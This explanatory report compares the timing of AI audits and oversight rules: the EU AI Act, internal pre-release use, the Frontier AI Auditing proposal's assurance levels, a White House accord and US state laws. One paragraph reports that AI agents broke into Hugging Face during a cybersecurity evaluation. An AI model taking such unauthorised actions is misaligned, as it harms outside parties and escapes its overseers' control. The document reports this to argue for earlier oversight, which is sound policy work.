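The developer reports its results to the AI Office and publishes a summary if this is needed to reduce risk. The evaluators have no veto, because the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office can investigate afterwards and fine a developer that has broken the Act's rules. Most large Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

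### Why release can be too late

A CV-screening tool does little harm until an employer uses it, so release is a reasonable deadline for checking it. But developers of the most capable general-purpose models use them internally before release. Staff use them to write software and run experiments, often with access to the company's own code and computers. An error or an unwanted action by the model can then do damage before there is any product, and thieves could also steal the model during this period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for auditors to examine how companies use their models internally.

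It is unclear how far the AI Act covers this period. According to Recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it does not specify when those duties begin for a model used only inside the company.

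Even an audit on the first day of staff use may come too late, because a model can cause harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to an August report by the independent evaluator METR. An outside assessor who waited for the results of such an evaluation would have started after the break-in. For the most capable models, someone should probably check how the company contains its tests before they begin.

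OpenAI has since added an earlier checkpoint. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff use to release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The first review is well timed because the company can still keep the model away from most of its staff. Like an internal audit, this review is early but not clearly independent. OpenAI set the requirement for itself and can change it.

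### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors examine the developer as well as its models. The auditors would verify the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would assess four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would need access to non-public information, including the internal workings of models, records of training and management decisions, and interviews with staff.

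An audit of one model can mislead people who treat it as an assessment of the whole company. The model may pass every test even though too many employees can copy it or managers ignore warnings from their own safety staff.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all developers of frontier AI, by which they mean models no more than a year behind the best.
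- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- At AAL-3, auditors would take still less on trust and examine the company's systems and processes more fully. Neither the technology nor the organisations for this exist yet.
- At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. This is not yet feasible either.

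At the first level, a company that wanted to hide a fault might succeed, as PIP did with its silicone. A developer's announcement that it has passed an audit at this level therefore does not rule out a hidden fault.

Auditors would periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as management. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a further review, and software would monitor for fast changes between reviews. Each conclusion would depend on stated assumptions and lapse when these no longer held. The board, top managers and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

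The proposal relies on insurers, investors and public buyers to demand audits, and on a new supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It doesn't let auditors stop a release. It would protect their independence with standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and with waiting periods for people moving between auditing and industry. Companies might still pay their auditors, although Brundage and colleagues want alternatives explored urgently.

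Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or might sell such audits. They know the work well, but they also stand to gain from demand for it. The paper only proposes a design, so there is no evidence yet on how many faults an AAL-2 audit would find that an AAL-1 audit would miss.

Part of the idea has already reached American policy. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

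The accord sets a calendar deadline for hiring auditors, whatever stage a company's models have reached. This could help, because an auditor already in place can examine a model before staff start to use it. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies must hire their auditors a month before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. An auditor's first contract may therefore depend on criteria that the company suggests. A company that misses the hiring deadline breaks a promise but not the law. Whether the accord leads to real scrutiny will depend on what access the auditors get and whether they may publish unwelcome findings. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 had promised to allow such publication.

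Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires independent third-party audits every year, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on American AI laws.

### The rules by timing

The table follows the order of a system's life and ends with the checks that depend on the calendar or on events.

| When | Rule or proposal | Who checks | What they examine | After a bad result |
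|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before staff use, and again before release | OpenAI's own reviews | The company, under its own rules | Whether the model is ready for the next stage | The company decides |
| Before release | EU AI Act, with a notified body | Notified body | Quality management, documentation, data and, if necessary, the model | No certificate |
| Before release | EU AI Act, internal control | Provider | Quality management, documentation and development process | Provider must correct the fault before release |
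| Before release to the public | China's measures on generative AI | Provider or hired assessor, then the authorities | Training data and answers | No lawful public release |
| Before release | EU code of practice (voluntary) | Developer and, with exceptions, external evaluators | Large-scale risks of the most capable models | Developer decides, and the AI Office may step in |
| Before an employer's first use, then yearly | New York City's Local Law 144 | Independent auditor | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Employer must publish the result but may keep the tool |
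| Yearly, and within 90 days of a modification | Colorado's 2024 act (never took effect) | Deployer or hired third party | Impact of the system | Not tried |
| After a decision against someone | Colorado's replacement, from January 2027 | Human reviewer, on request | That one decision | Deployer may change the decision |
| By 31 December 2026 | White House accord (voluntary) | Outside auditors that the companies hire | Probably internal controls, with standards due in January 2027 | No legal penalty under the accord |
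| Every year | Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Independent third party | Compliance with the act, presumably | Depends on the act's enforcement |
| At intervals, after major changes and continuously | *Frontier AI Auditing* (proposal) | Independent auditors | The whole company, including internal use of models | Report to the board and sometimes to regulators |
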